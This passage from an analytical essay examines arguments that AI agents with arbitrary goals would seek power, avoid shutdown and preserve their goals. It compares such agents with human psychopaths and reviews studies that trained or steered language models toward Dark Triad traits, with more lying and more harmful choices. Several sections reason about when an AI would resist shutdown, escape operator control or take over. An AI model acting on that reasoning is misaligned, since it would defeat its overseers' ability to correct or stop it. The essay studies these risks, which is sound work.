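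Turner and colleagues allowed for any beliefs a forecaster might have about the rewards, and looked at what happens when the same rewards are shuffled among the states. Suppose one action leads to shutdown and another leads to a choice between states X and Y. The agent stays for good in whichever of the three it reaches, and is patient enough that any rewards on the way hardly matter. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three states. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, and the agent avoids shutdown in the other four.

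The theorem compares two actions that lead to separate regions, neither of which the agent could reach by any other action. If, after some relabelling of states, the first region lets the agent do everything it could do in the second, then the first action is more likely to be optimal than the second for at least half of the shufflings. This holds for every γ and for any beliefs that spread probability over finitely many reward functions. Shutdown is usually a state that leads only to itself, so a region with more options will generally contain a relabelled copy of shutdown.

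The power of a state s, in their sense, is how well an agent starting there can expect to do, averaged over the goals it might have:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can obtain from state s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for s. They subtract R(s) because power concerns the future. The fraction in front keeps power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. They prove that, for most ways of shuffling rewards among states, states offering more options have at least as much power as states offering fewer.

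These results are real, but they concern an agent that already plans perfectly for an unspecified reward. They don't explain how an agent gets its goals. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources, leaving less for everyone else.

### Gallow's three biases

Gallow finds three kinds of choice that an agent with random goals would tend to favour. The first is choosing options that leave less to chance. A guaranteed outcome may be wonderful or terrible by the agent's standards, while a mixture of many possible outcomes will usually be close to average. The guaranteed outcome is therefore more likely to be the best option available, and also more likely to be the worst.

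If the utilities follow the same normal distribution, or bell curve, the spread in an option's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. That square root is 1 for a certain outcome, about 0.71 for a coin flip and 0.5 for four equally likely outcomes. An agent choosing among two certain outcomes and a coin flip between two other outcomes will pick the coin flip about 30 percent of the time and each certain outcome about 35 percent of the time.

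The effect is small, and it doesn't obviously favour anything on Bostrom's list. For example, an agent that makes itself more intelligent may find its future choices harder to foresee, which leaves more to chance. Gallow also proves that if the agent may care about which option it took as well as what follows, each of n options has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen, so the forecaster can't rule any of them out. That minimum is 25 percent with three options and 12.5 percent with four.

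The next bias is towards keeping present desires. Suppose an agent will later choose between a and b, and can first change its desires so that it is certain to choose a. It could end up with a and its old desires, b and its old desires, or a and its new desires. Two of these three outcomes require it to keep its desires. If the strength of its desire for each outcome is drawn independently from the same distribution, it will keep its desires two times in three. Gallow claims only that the probability is above one half in cases like this, and that the same mechanism probably works in many others.

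Finally, the agent favours actions that lead to more choices later. In one of Gallow's examples, it can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are 20 prizes and it knows what they are, it takes the first only if that is its favourite. The chance of this is one in twenty, so it will almost certainly wait.

Preferring options that leave more choices later can make an agent less likely to survive. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game and leaves it alive, or play Russian roulette with one chance in six of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. All else equal, a random-goal agent will probably play, because many more of its possible plans begin that way. This looks perverse, but it follows from the model's assumptions. Being alive after three rounds counts as a completely different outcome from being alive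 after none, with its own utility, and dying is on average no worse than any other outcome.

Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe. A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. The biases also don't clearly favor getting rid of humans. People might threaten the agent's existence, but without them it could face fewer choices, since other agents keep forcing decisions on it.

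I would accept that conclusion for a forecaster who knows neither the agent's goals nor its situation.

It is weaker once the situation is known. An AI whose operators are about to switch it off faces a choice like the one between the two doors, and the probability can then be well above one half.

### When outcomes resemble each other

All these figures depend on treating outcomes as separate items with unrelated utilities. Thorstad illustrates the problem with an example he calls Dreamland. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with a huge network of states in which the agent only counts sheep. The agent can move freely within the network but can never leave it. If the network is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do outside, so by Turner and colleagues' theorem, most ways of shuffling the utilities among outcomes favour going in.

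If this result is right, we could make AI safe just by telling it about Dreamland. A natural reply is that a sensible agent would value the sheep-counting states similarly because they are all much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but points out that it gives up the method of counting states. If a thousand sheep-counting states are worth no more than one, the fact that shutdown is a single state no longer shows that agents will avoid it.

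The same thing can happen at the first door. If someone describes A as five slightly different outcomes, lets the agent choose among them, and draws a separate utility for each, the probability of taking the second door falls from 3/4 to 3/8, even though only the description has changed. Giving similar outcomes similar utilities would prevent this, but the forecaster would have to know which outcomes the agent regards as similar. An agent that loves one particular shade of grey, for example, will not regard three shades of grey as alike.

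A defender of the argument can say that some differences matter under more goals than others do. A planet covered in paperclip factories and a planet covered in forests differ in so many ways that few agents would value them equally, whereas two ways of counting sheep differ in very few. This is plausible, and it favours an agent with real influence over the world. But the forecaster is then relying on a judgement about which goals are likely, as well as on rationality.

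### Power as a range of possibilities

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) thinks the claim about power contains an important truth and tries to state it without Turner and colleagues' assumptions about rewards. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, though he doubts that every advanced agent must. He treats the agent's utility function as random, with three conditions: shuffling the same utilities among the outcomes gives an equally likely function, no range of functions has zero probability, and the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes.

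Unlike Gallow's conditions, these allow utilities to depend on one another. But they still have the problem of similarity, because shuffling makes every pair of outcomes equally likely to have similar utilities.

Tarsney defines an agent's power by the lotteries it can bring about. One position is more powerful than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position, because the extra lotteries suit some goals and an agent with other goals can ignore them. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose the more powerful position.

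For example, suppose there are three outcomes. In a weak position, the agent can raise the probability of any one of them to 50 percent, leaving 25 percent for each of the others. In a strong position, it can raise that probability to 80 percent, leaving 10 percent for each of the others. An agent that values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0 expects a value of 0.625 from the weak position and 0.85 from the strong one. Any other agent will also prefer the strong position, unless it values all three outcomes equally.

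Tarsney argues that several items on Bostrom's list fit this pattern fairly well. An agent that survives could do nothing and get roughly the same outcome as if it had been destroyed. An agent with free information can ignore it and act as it would have anyway. Resources fit less neatly, because the claim that they help with every goal requires some idealisation.

Gallow objected that calling power useful is trivial if power means being able to get what one wants at no cost. Free birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena are useful in the same sense, but nobody expects superintelligent robots to seek them. Tarsney replies that his results also show that an agent will accept costs and risks for power. The agent in the example would leave the weak position for a chance at the strong one, even if failure meant its worst outcome, as long as the risk of failure was below about 26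 percent.

### Where power gives no ranking

Real choices are rarely this simple, because most actions open up some possibilities and close off others. Tarsney extends his definition to some of these cases by comparing only how widely an agent can influence outcomes, regardless of which outcomes they are. But he proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

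His proof works for any number of outcomes above two, so take four. In one position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome and gets each of the others with probability 1/3. In the other, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, and the other three have 1/6 each. Now compare two kinds of agent:

| Agent | Eliminate one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
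| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one thing it dislikes, while the agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one thing it likes. Random agents will therefore tend to choose the first position if most of them are easy to please, and the other if most are hard to please. Both possibilities fit Tarsney's three conditions, either exactly or as closely as one likes. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind of agent is more common therefore can't tell which position is more powerful in any sense that predicts behaviour.

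This difficulty shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both agents in the table would value absolute power at 1, and no agent could do better. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is a better guide to the behavior of an AI with a good chance of taking over the world than to that of an AI with many rivals of similar strength. For an AI with many such rivals, seeking power is risky and rules out other things, such as a quiet life.

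Even then, the agent has to compare absolute power with what it already has. Suppose a successful bid for absolute power would bring about its best outcome, which it values at 1, and a failed bid its worst, which it values at 0. If its present prospects are worth 0.5, it will make the attempt when the chance of success is above 50 percent, but if they are worth 0.95, the chance must be above 95 percent. So a forecaster who knows that an AI could take over still needs to know how much it values its prospects without a takeover.

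More power for one agent also doesn't always mean less for others. In Tarsney's example, a group of very deferential friends order a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but if any of them asked for something else, the rest would agree, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. This is likely between humans and an AI with strange goals, but it doesn't follow from the definition of power.

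### How far an agent would go

Thorstad thinks that arguments for catastrophe must show that AIs would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity, not just that they would tend to seek power. Most people want money, and the contents of a bank vault would help them achieve many of their goals. But Thorstad says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people would want to rule the world even if they could.

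The comparison shows that an agent may forgo a useful means because of other things it cares about. It doesn't show that an AI would hold back, because Thorstad is restrained by moral values that a paperclip maximiser lacks. For an agent with random goals, harm to humans is as likely to count in favour of an action as against it.

He also objects that Turner and colleagues' theorem is about avoiding shutdown, which matters mainly if the AI is already doing something dangerous. Power in their sense is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and an agent might want that to help humanity or save the whales. The objection is fair, because although an AI that resists shutdown is a problem for its operators whatever it wants, a further argument is needed to show that it would take control of everything.

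Thorstad's most important objection is that the share of value shuffles that would make an agent harmful doesn't show how dangerous the agent is. Suppose Thorstad can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but this doesn't mean that he could easily have been one. If he could also blackmail her (−150) or murder her (−500), there would be 24 ways to assign the four values, and 18 of them would make some crime his favourite option. Adding these crimes makes most assignments favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more dangerous.

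The best reply is that the shufflings can describe what a forecaster should believe about an agent when nothing favours one assignment of values over another, whether or not Thorstad could easily have ended up with those values. But this defends the model only for forecasters who are that ignorant. Anyone who knows that the agent is a philosopher brought up among humans should not treat all 24 assignments as equally likely, and anyone who knows how engineers trained an AI has some evidence about its goals. Tarsney accepts that actual AIs may not have anything like random goals. He adds that if they did, exact probabilities would hardly matter, since even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligence will seek power is more than enough to worry about.

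### What it means to promote a goal

Bostrom's argument also assumes that acquiring vast resources would promote almost any goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin asks what "promote" means here. The obvious definition, that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, leaves open what that likelihood is being compared with.

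Promoting a goal can't mean making it more likely than if the agent did nothing, because doing nothing is sometimes the best way to get what one wants. Comparing the goal's chances before and after the action doesn't work either. Sharadin imagines an academic, Artie, who wants tenure. He has an 88 percent chance of publishing regularly, which would give him a 95 percent chance of tenure; a 10 percent chance of publishing now and then, which would give him a 75 percent chance; and a 2 percent chance of never publishing, which would give him a 0.1 percent chance. Overall, he starts with about a 91 percent chance of tenure. If he decides to publish now and then, his chance drops to 75 percent, so by this comparison he has set back his goal, even though publishing now and then is a far better way to get tenure than never publishing.

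Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only compared with some alternative. Publishing occasionally promotes getting tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Bostrom's argument can then be read as making either of two claims. The first is that acquiring extreme resources promotes almost any goal compared with acquiring none. This is true, but it makes an AI dangerous only if those are its only options. The second is that acquiring extreme resources promotes almost any goal compared with acquiring moderate ones. This would make an AI dangerous in many situations, but it doesn't hold for every goal. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

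He also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the goal describes. This view supports Bostrom's argument even less, because owning a lot of energy does not in itself make the world more like one in which the agent has counted every grain of sand on a beach.

One reply is that Bostrom was thinking of open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, for which no amount of resources is enough. Sharadin answers that nobody has shown that most possible goals are like this. He adds that having extreme resources may be better than having moderate ones even though *pursuing* them is not, because the attempt is harder and can fail in worse ways. Gallow drew the same distinction with his billion-dollar example, and it applies equally to open-ended goals.

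Even the gum buyer could benefit from extra resources, since it might drop its one dollar on the way or find the shop closed. If extra resources raised the chance of success from 99.9 percent to 99.99 percent, an agent that cared only about succeeding would want them, provided that getting them took no time and carried no risk. For an agent in a hurry, like the one fetching milk, even a small delay might outweigh the gain. So an observer can't tell from a modest goal alone whether an agent's behaviour will be modest or extreme. The observer would also need to know what the agent would give up for a slightly better chance of success.

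Random-goal models already compare each option with its alternatives, so Sharadin's point barely weakens them. In the two-door example, the probability of 3/4 applies to a choice between one outcome and three. If a third door led to a choice among three other outcomes, the agent would take each of the three-outcome doors with probability 3/7.

### Would a rational agent keep its goal?

Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject it in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They distinguish instrumental rationality, which they call means-rationality, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The argument for instrumental convergence uses only means-rationality. They argue that an agent that abandons its goal doesn't violate means-rationality, because it has not failed to take a required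 means to any goal it has.

Suppose the woman in Way's example stops wanting to give up smoking and then buys cigarettes. She may be wrong about what to want, but her purchase doesn't defeat a goal she still has. Means-rationality governs how she pursues a goal while she has it, and on this view it doesn't require her to keep it.

In the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a commenter called this a debate over words. Gandhi wanted to avoid murder even if he later stopped minding it. An agent that cares in this way, like the friend in Bostrom's example who wants to go on caring, has a reason to protect its goal while it still has it, so the timing problem never arises.

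Another reply in that discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* expresses such preferences as E[Σₜ V₀(sₜ)]. The agent uses its current values, V₀, to judge the state of the world at every future time t, and maximises the expected total. Suppose a machine values paperclips and makes 100 a day. If it accepts a change that would make it produce only staples, it expects to make no paperclips over the next ten days instead of 1,000. Accepting is therefore worse by its current values, even though the machine would be content with the change afterwards.

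If the machine instead judged each day by the values it had on that day, it might lose nothing by the change. A machine that would value 100 staples tomorrow as highly as it values 100 paperclips today would be indifferent, and one that could make 200 staples a day would prefer to change. Both kinds of machine choose effective means to what they want, so means-rationality alone doesn't determine which kind an AI will be.

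Southan and colleagues are therefore right that rationality doesn't require every agent to keep its goals. But the agents in Bostrom's examples want the world to contain more paperclips or more digits of pi, regardless of whether they will still want this later, and such an agent will normally resist a change of goal. The commenter who gave the formula thought that AIs will plausibly have preferences of this kind, because humans roughly do, current AIs seem to have them to some extent, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs without them. The random-goal model leaves out these reasons for expecting engineers to build one kind of agent rather than another.

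## Human psychopathy as a comparison

An agent with randomly drawn goals is hard to picture, so people who worry about AI often compare it to a psychopath. They imagine both as clever, calm, good at planning and indifferent to everyone else. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, for example, expects some future AIs to be "ruthless sociopaths" by default. Other people find the comparison almost comforting, since human societies have always contained psychopaths and survived them.

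Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation and impulsive antisocial conduct. Psychologists usually assess it with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which the psychologist Robert Hare developed for male offenders. A trained assessor interviews the person, reads the prison or hospital files, and scores twenty items as 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present), for a maximum total of 40. Researchers in North America usually count a score of 30 or more as psychopathy, and some in Europe use 25.

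Most of the items fall into two groups, called factors. Factor 1 covers how the person treats others and what he feels, including superficial charm, lying, manipulation, lack of remorse and lack of empathy. Factor 2 covers how he lives, including impulsiveness, a constant need for stimulation, irresponsibility, a lack of realistic long-term goals, and crimes that began in childhood.

Factor 1 has only eight items, so a person with all of those traits and no others would score 16, at least 14 points short of the threshold of 30. Most of the missing points would have to come from Factor 2, because only a few items belong to neither factor. A paperclip maximiser would probably score very low on Factor 2, since it has a very clear long-term goal and acts on impulse only if that produces paperclips. The cold planner people imagine when they call an AI a psychopath would therefore not count as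 one on Hare's checklist.

Writers on AI use "sociopath" loosely to mean "psychopath", and it isn't a separate diagnosis. The official psychiatric diagnosis is antisocial personality disorder, which depends mostly on a person's conduct. According to *Moral identity in psychopathy* (2010), researchers traditionally regarded psychopaths as a subset of people with that disorder, but current research suggests that psychopathic traits lie on a continuum across the whole population. Many studies therefore give questionnaires to students or other volunteers and compare high scorers with low scorers. This costs less than Hare's method, but it relies on people describing themselves honestly. Ray, Hall and colleagues point out in *The Relation Between Self-Reported Psychopathic Traits and Distorted Response Styles* that researchers worry about this because lying is a core feature of psychopathy.

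### What restrains a human psychopath

Suppose a psychopathic swindler befriends elderly people and persuades them to hand over their savings. A detective who has never met him can guess that he will spend the money on himself, enjoy being admired for it, and leave town before the police arrive. The swindler wants the same things as many other people but is callous about how he gets them. The volunteers with high psychopathy scores in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* fit this pattern, as they reported threatening and bullying people and using force to get money or goods.

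An AI with arbitrary values might also steal money, since money is useful for many goals, but the detective couldn't guess what it would do next. It would have no reason to buy a sports car or look for admirers unless doing so served its goal. The swindler is easier to predict because he has ordinary desires, which have nothing to do with his rationality.

The psychopath's desires also limit the damage he does. A second house matters less to him than the first, and at some point he would rather enjoy his money than risk prison for more. He also needs restaurants, doctors and people to impress, so the death of everyone else would be a disaster for him. This protects humanity even if he isn't kind. An AI whose goal required living people would also have a reason to keep them alive, though they might not live well, as in the example of the nanny with the dopamine drip. An AI that wanted only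 paperclips or digits of pi would need people only as long as they were useful.

The swindler has only one body. He can be in only one town at a time, he has to sleep, and a locked cell stops him. Software can run as many copies, and stopping one needn't stop the others. Those copies still need computers, which take up space and use electricity, so an AI has physical limits too, though weaker ones. Whether an AI minds losing a copy depends on its values. The swindler fears death for its own sake, whereas a paperclip maximiser would sacrifice a copy of itself for enough paperclips.

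A psychopath also depends on other people. He can't grow all his own food or perform his own surgery, and an accomplice he cheats may go to the police. An AI depends on the people who make its chips, run its power stations and repair its machines. This dependence restrains the AI because of what it can't do alone, so a forecaster can rely on the restraint without knowing the AI's goals. The restraint will weaken if machines learn to do this work themselves.

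Finally, people can deter the swindler. Criminal law threatens people with the loss of money, freedom or life, and nearly everyone, including him, wants to keep these. But even among humans, a penalty works only if the person minds it. *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders* (Newman and Kosson, 1986) mentions an experiment from 1970 in which psychopaths were worse than other people at avoiding mistakes that led to electric shocks, but not mistakes that cost them money. An AI with unknown values might be indifferent to both penalties. Its operators could threaten to shut it down, which would interfere with most goals, but they wouldn't know how much it minded.

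The size of the prize matters as well. Suppose the swindler's ordinary life is worth 100 to him, a successful crime would raise this to 200, and prison is worth 0. He will commit the crime if

(1 − p) × 200 > 100,

where p is the chance that the police catch him. He is therefore deterred if p is above 50 percent. Now suppose an AI expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if it obeys its operators, 1,000 if it escapes their control, and 0 if they catch it and shut it down. The operators would need a better than 90 percent chance of catching it. Human psychopaths rarely face a choice like this, because no crime they could realistically commit would give them ten times as much of everything they want. An AI with an open-ended goal and enough ability might face one.

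So a forecaster can expect an AI with arbitrary values to share the restraints that depend on its circumstances, but not the ones that depend on wanting ordinary human things. For example, it will need others to provide its electricity until it can supply its own.

### Is the psychopath a cold logician?

In films, the psychopath is often a genius who plans everything and never loses his temper. Actual psychopaths often commit badly planned crimes with a high risk of being caught, and they repeat behaviour that others have punished them for. Kiehl and Hoffman estimated in 2011 that about 93 percent of adult male psychopaths in the United States were in prison, in jail, on parole or on probation. A population of careful planners would presumably do better. (The figure may exaggerate their failures, since psychologists developed the checklist with offenders and may overlook psychopaths who stay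 out of trouble.)

Newman and Kosson tested how well psychopaths learn from punishment. They gave Hare's checklist to sixty white male prisoners, who then had to learn by trial and error when to respond to a stimulus and when to hold back. In one condition, the prisoners earned money for correct responses and lost money if they responded when they should have held back. In the other, they could only lose money, either by responding wrongly or by failing to respond.

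When they could win money as well as lose it, psychopaths failed to hold back a response significantly more often than the other prisoners did (p < .05). When their only aim was to avoid losing money, they did as well as the others. So they could learn from punishment, but learned poorly from it while pursuing a reward. This is a serious handicap for a criminal, because most crimes carry both a possible reward and a possible punishment.

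Later results are mixed, and not every experiment with prisoners has found this deficit. *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders* compared three groups, 65 people in all: violent offenders with antisocial personality disorder and psychopathy, violent offenders with the disorder but not psychopathy, and non-offenders. Both groups of offenders tended to make more errors of this kind than the non-offenders, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06). Group membership accounted for about 9 percent of the variation that the experiment's other factors didn't explain (partial η² = .09). Larger punishments had no significant effect on the number of errors. Because the offenders without psychopathy also tended to do worse, the problem may have more to do with antisocial behaviour in general than with psychopathy.

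Epstein, Poythress and Brandon found in *The Self-Report Psychopathy Scale and Passive Avoidance Learning* that people with higher psychopathy scores made more of these errors, but that intelligence confounded the relationship. Anxiety may also matter, since the deficit appears mainly in psychopaths with low anxiety, according to *Psychopathy-related traits and the use of reward and social information*. In that study, people who scored high on fearlessness also made less use of information about which choices had been rewarded before, so their difficulty may not be limited to punishment.

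Researchers disagree about the cause. One theory is that psychopaths feel little fear and so form only weak associations between an act and its punishment. *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy* describes a computer simulation in which weakening these associations reproduced the performance of psychopathic offenders. Newman instead thinks that once psychopaths are focused on a goal, they fail to notice other information, including emotional information. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* fits this theory fairly well. Psychopaths in that study showed a wide variety of emotional responses when the researchers asked them to try, so at least some of them may be able to feel things they usually don't.

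Newman's psychopath misses information that matters to his own goals, which makes him worse at getting what he wants. He resembles a paperclip maximiser a little, since both ignore everything except their goal, but a paperclip maximiser would attend closely to a punishment that could leave it with fewer paperclips.

The evidence therefore suggests that psychopaths aren't unusually rational, though it doesn't show that they are all bad at planning. Adults outside prison with many psychopathic traits have even made slightly better decisions than others on a risky task, but they were worse at holding back a response. Lacking empathy doesn't make a mind logical, so an AI that cares about nobody could be very good or very bad at planning.

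### Do psychopaths know that their acts are wrong?

Some psychologists and philosophers have argued that psychopaths fail to understand morality, rather than merely ignoring it. Much of their evidence comes from a task that the psychologist Elliot Turiel developed for children in the 1970s. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains, the researcher describes an act, such as hitting another child or wearing pyjamas to school, and asks whether it is wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the head teacher allowed it or in another country, and why. By the age of four, most children say that hitting would still be wrong because it hurts someone, but that wearing pyjamas would be fine if the rules changed.

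In 1995 the British psychologist James Blair gave a version of this task to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in high-security hospitals. The psychopaths largely failed to distinguish the two kinds of act, and they were less likely to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why something was wrong. They still treated acts like hitting someone as moral wrongs, but they treated breaches of etiquette just as seriously, and said, for example, that talking in class would be wrong even if the teacher permitted it.

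This is a strange mistake for people who supposedly have no moral sense. They may have been trying to make a good impression, since a man who hopes to leave a secure hospital has an obvious reason to tell a psychologist that he takes all rules seriously.

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) redesigned the task so that calling everything a moral wrong would no longer help. They told 109 imprisoned offenders that half of the acts on a list were morally wrong and the other half broke only a convention, and asked them to say which was which. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but IQ and some parts of the psychopathy score did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to infer that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

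The study is larger than Blair's and better designed for testing people who may lie. But an offender could do well just by knowing which acts other people consider morally wrong. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an attempt to separate this knowledge from people's own moral standards. Researchers asked some American online workers whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others whether society would. Psychopathy seems to affect both people's own standards and their understanding of society's.

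The task may not test moral understanding well. Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, points out that its criteria don't always coincide. Pinching someone hurts, but it is plausibly less wrong than parking across the entrance to a motorway at rush hour. People can also sometimes waive moral rules, as boxers do when they permit each other to throw punches. A person who gives unusual answers may therefore understand morality but have an unusual view of authority.

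*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 27 samples, with 4,376 participants in total, from studies that used other tasks. Some studies asked about dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a train that would otherwise kill five people. Others tested moral reasoning by asking people to choose the most important reasons for a moral decision. The overall correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was .14 (95 percent confidence interval .06 to .22). The correlation was .16 for the dilemmas and .10 for moral reasoning, and the latter was not statistically significant.

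A correlation of .14 is small. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, about 54 percent of the more psychopathic half of participants would be in the half with more unusual moral judgements, compared with 46 percent of the other half. The true correlation may be smaller, because published studies gave an average of .18 and unpublished ones only .03, though this difference also fell just short of significance. The results also varied widely between studies. *Rational, emotional, or both?* found that different parts of the checklist were associated with opposite moral decisions among offenders, so people with the same total score might answer very differently.

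Marshall and colleagues also had to decide what counts as a deficit. On the dilemmas, they counted willingness to kill one person to save several as the unusual answer. But many utilitarians would give that answer after careful thought, and it could show either callousness or concern for the people who would be saved.

Their results fit the idea that psychopaths mostly understand morality but don't care enough to act on it. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) supports this, finding that psychopathic traits affected what people said they would do but not what they judged acceptable. But researchers who ask more specific questions sometimes find a difference in judgement too. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* asked separately about hurting people and frightening them,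 and found that people with high psychopathy scores differed from others in their judgements about causing fear.

The orthogonality thesis requires that a mind can understand what others value and still not value it. If psychopaths do understand and not care, they are a real example of this. They are a weaker example than the paperclip maximiser, because their final goals are ordinary and only their concern for others is missing.

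### Psychopaths and moral rationalism

Philosophers have used the same evidence to test moral rationalism, which implies that anyone who isn't moved by morality has a fault in their reasoning. In *How Psychopaths Threaten Moral Rationalism* (2002), Shaun Nichols argued that psychopaths don't fit this prediction. A rationalist might suggest that they can't see things from other people's point of view, but skilled manipulators are often good at this, and autistic children, who often find it difficult, still distinguished moral from conventional rules in Blair's experiments. Nichols concluded that psychopaths' lack of emotional response to suffering explains their indifference better than any fault in their reasoning.

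He also asked students about an imaginary psychopath who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but doesn't care. Most thought the psychopath really did understand that it was wrong. This result counts mainly against moral internalism, because the students could imagine someone who makes a moral judgement but has no motive to act on it. However, it shows only what people mean by "understand", not whether anyone like this exists.

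Heidi Maibom replied in *Moral Unreason* (2005) that psychopaths do have impaired practical reason. They are impulsive, give too little thought to the consequences of their actions, and often fail to do what their own goals require. A rationalist should expect people with these impairments to behave badly. Newman and Kosson's experiment supports her description, since the psychopaths kept making responses that cost them money.

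But this kind of irrationality doesn't seem to explain a lack of concern for other people. Many impulsive people feel terrible guilt, and the violent offenders without psychopathy also tended to have trouble learning from punishment. Maibom needs to show that the fault in psychopaths' reasoning produces their callousness, not just that the two occur together.

In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), Jeanette Kennett observed that many autistic people find it hard to sense what others feel but care a great deal about doing the right thing. They may work out what morality requires by thinking about rules and reasons. If so, empathy is not essential for moral concern, and psychopaths may instead lack a respect for reasons in general. Kennett thought this would also explain why psychopaths neglect their own future interests. Her best evidence is that conscientious autistic people like these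 exist. A sentimentalist, who thinks morality depends on emotion, can reply that they may still be distressed by someone's suffering once they know about it.

Later experiments make the dispute harder to settle. Nichols relied partly on Blair's finding that psychopaths make defective moral judgements, but Aharoni and colleagues cast doubt on that finding. If psychopaths' moral judgements are normal, the rationalist has to explain why those judgements don't motivate them. The rationalist can still reply that psychopaths plan poorly and so are not fully rational.

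Psychopaths don't reason perfectly, so they are poor examples of Gibbard's coherent Caligula and can't show whether a perfect reasoner could be indifferent to morality. An AI that planned much better than any human psychopath might be a better test, but a rationalist could still say that planning well is only part of being rational. The AI would be just as dangerous to people in its way whether or not it counted as rational.

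### Language models on psychopathy scales

Researchers have recently begun giving psychopathy questionnaires to language models, usually as part of a test of three related traits called the "Dark Triad". These are psychopathy, narcissism (grandiosity and a sense of entitlement) and Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation). In a common test, the Short Dark Triad, a person rates 27 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

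The scores are easy to change. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025), one model scored 1.33 for psychopathy by default and 3.89 when its instructions described a personality low in conscientiousness. When the instructions described someone moderately extraverted, the model scored exactly 3.00 on all three dark traits. Moderate extraversion has no obvious connection with moderate psychopathy, so the model was probably choosing the middle answer to every question.

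*Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) examines this kind of distortion by asking seven models to assess themselves while trying to look as good or as bad as possible, either for a job or for a forensic evaluation. The questions are also a problem, because the paper's list of psychopathic traits includes thrill-seeking and low anxiety, and it is unclear what either would mean for a language model.

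Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, went further and trained models to have these traits. They trained seven models to answer existing questionnaires as a very psychopathic, narcissistic or Machiavellian person would, with as few as 36 questions in a training set. They then tested the models with moral dilemmas, a task in which the models could lie, and the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire that shares no questions with the training sets.

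The models trained on psychopathy scored 3.58 on psychopathy, up from 2.16 before training. In dilemmas where both the usual moral rules and the consequences count against causing harm, they chose harm 50 percent of the time, up from 22 percent. They also told an average of 1.53 lies out of a possible three, up from 1.03. The training questions contained no instructions to lie or harm anyone, so the training affected behavior beyond the answers it rewarded.

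Lulla and colleagues, who tested 318 people for comparison, say these changes closely mirror human antisocial behaviour, but some details don't match. The models trained on psychopathy scored even higher for Machiavellianism than for psychopathy. They also lied more than they had before training, whereas how much the human participants lied did not help predict their psychopathy scores. The training also made the models worse at following instructions in general, because it left them too prone to giving short answers.

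A different method is to change a model's internal activity while it runs. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into many "features", each associated with a theme. They found some features by searching for labels such as "narcissistic", and others by comparing the model's activity when it played a manipulative character with its activity when it played a kind one. They then strengthened each set in Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, and tested it with the Short Dark Triad and twelve questions about what it would do in everyday situations.

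| Condition | Short Dark Triad | Choices in situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 2.56 | 1.38 |
| Features found by label | 2.96 | 1.33 |
| Features found by comparing characters | 3.31 | 2.15 |
| Told to play a Machiavellian character | 4.66 | 4.83 |

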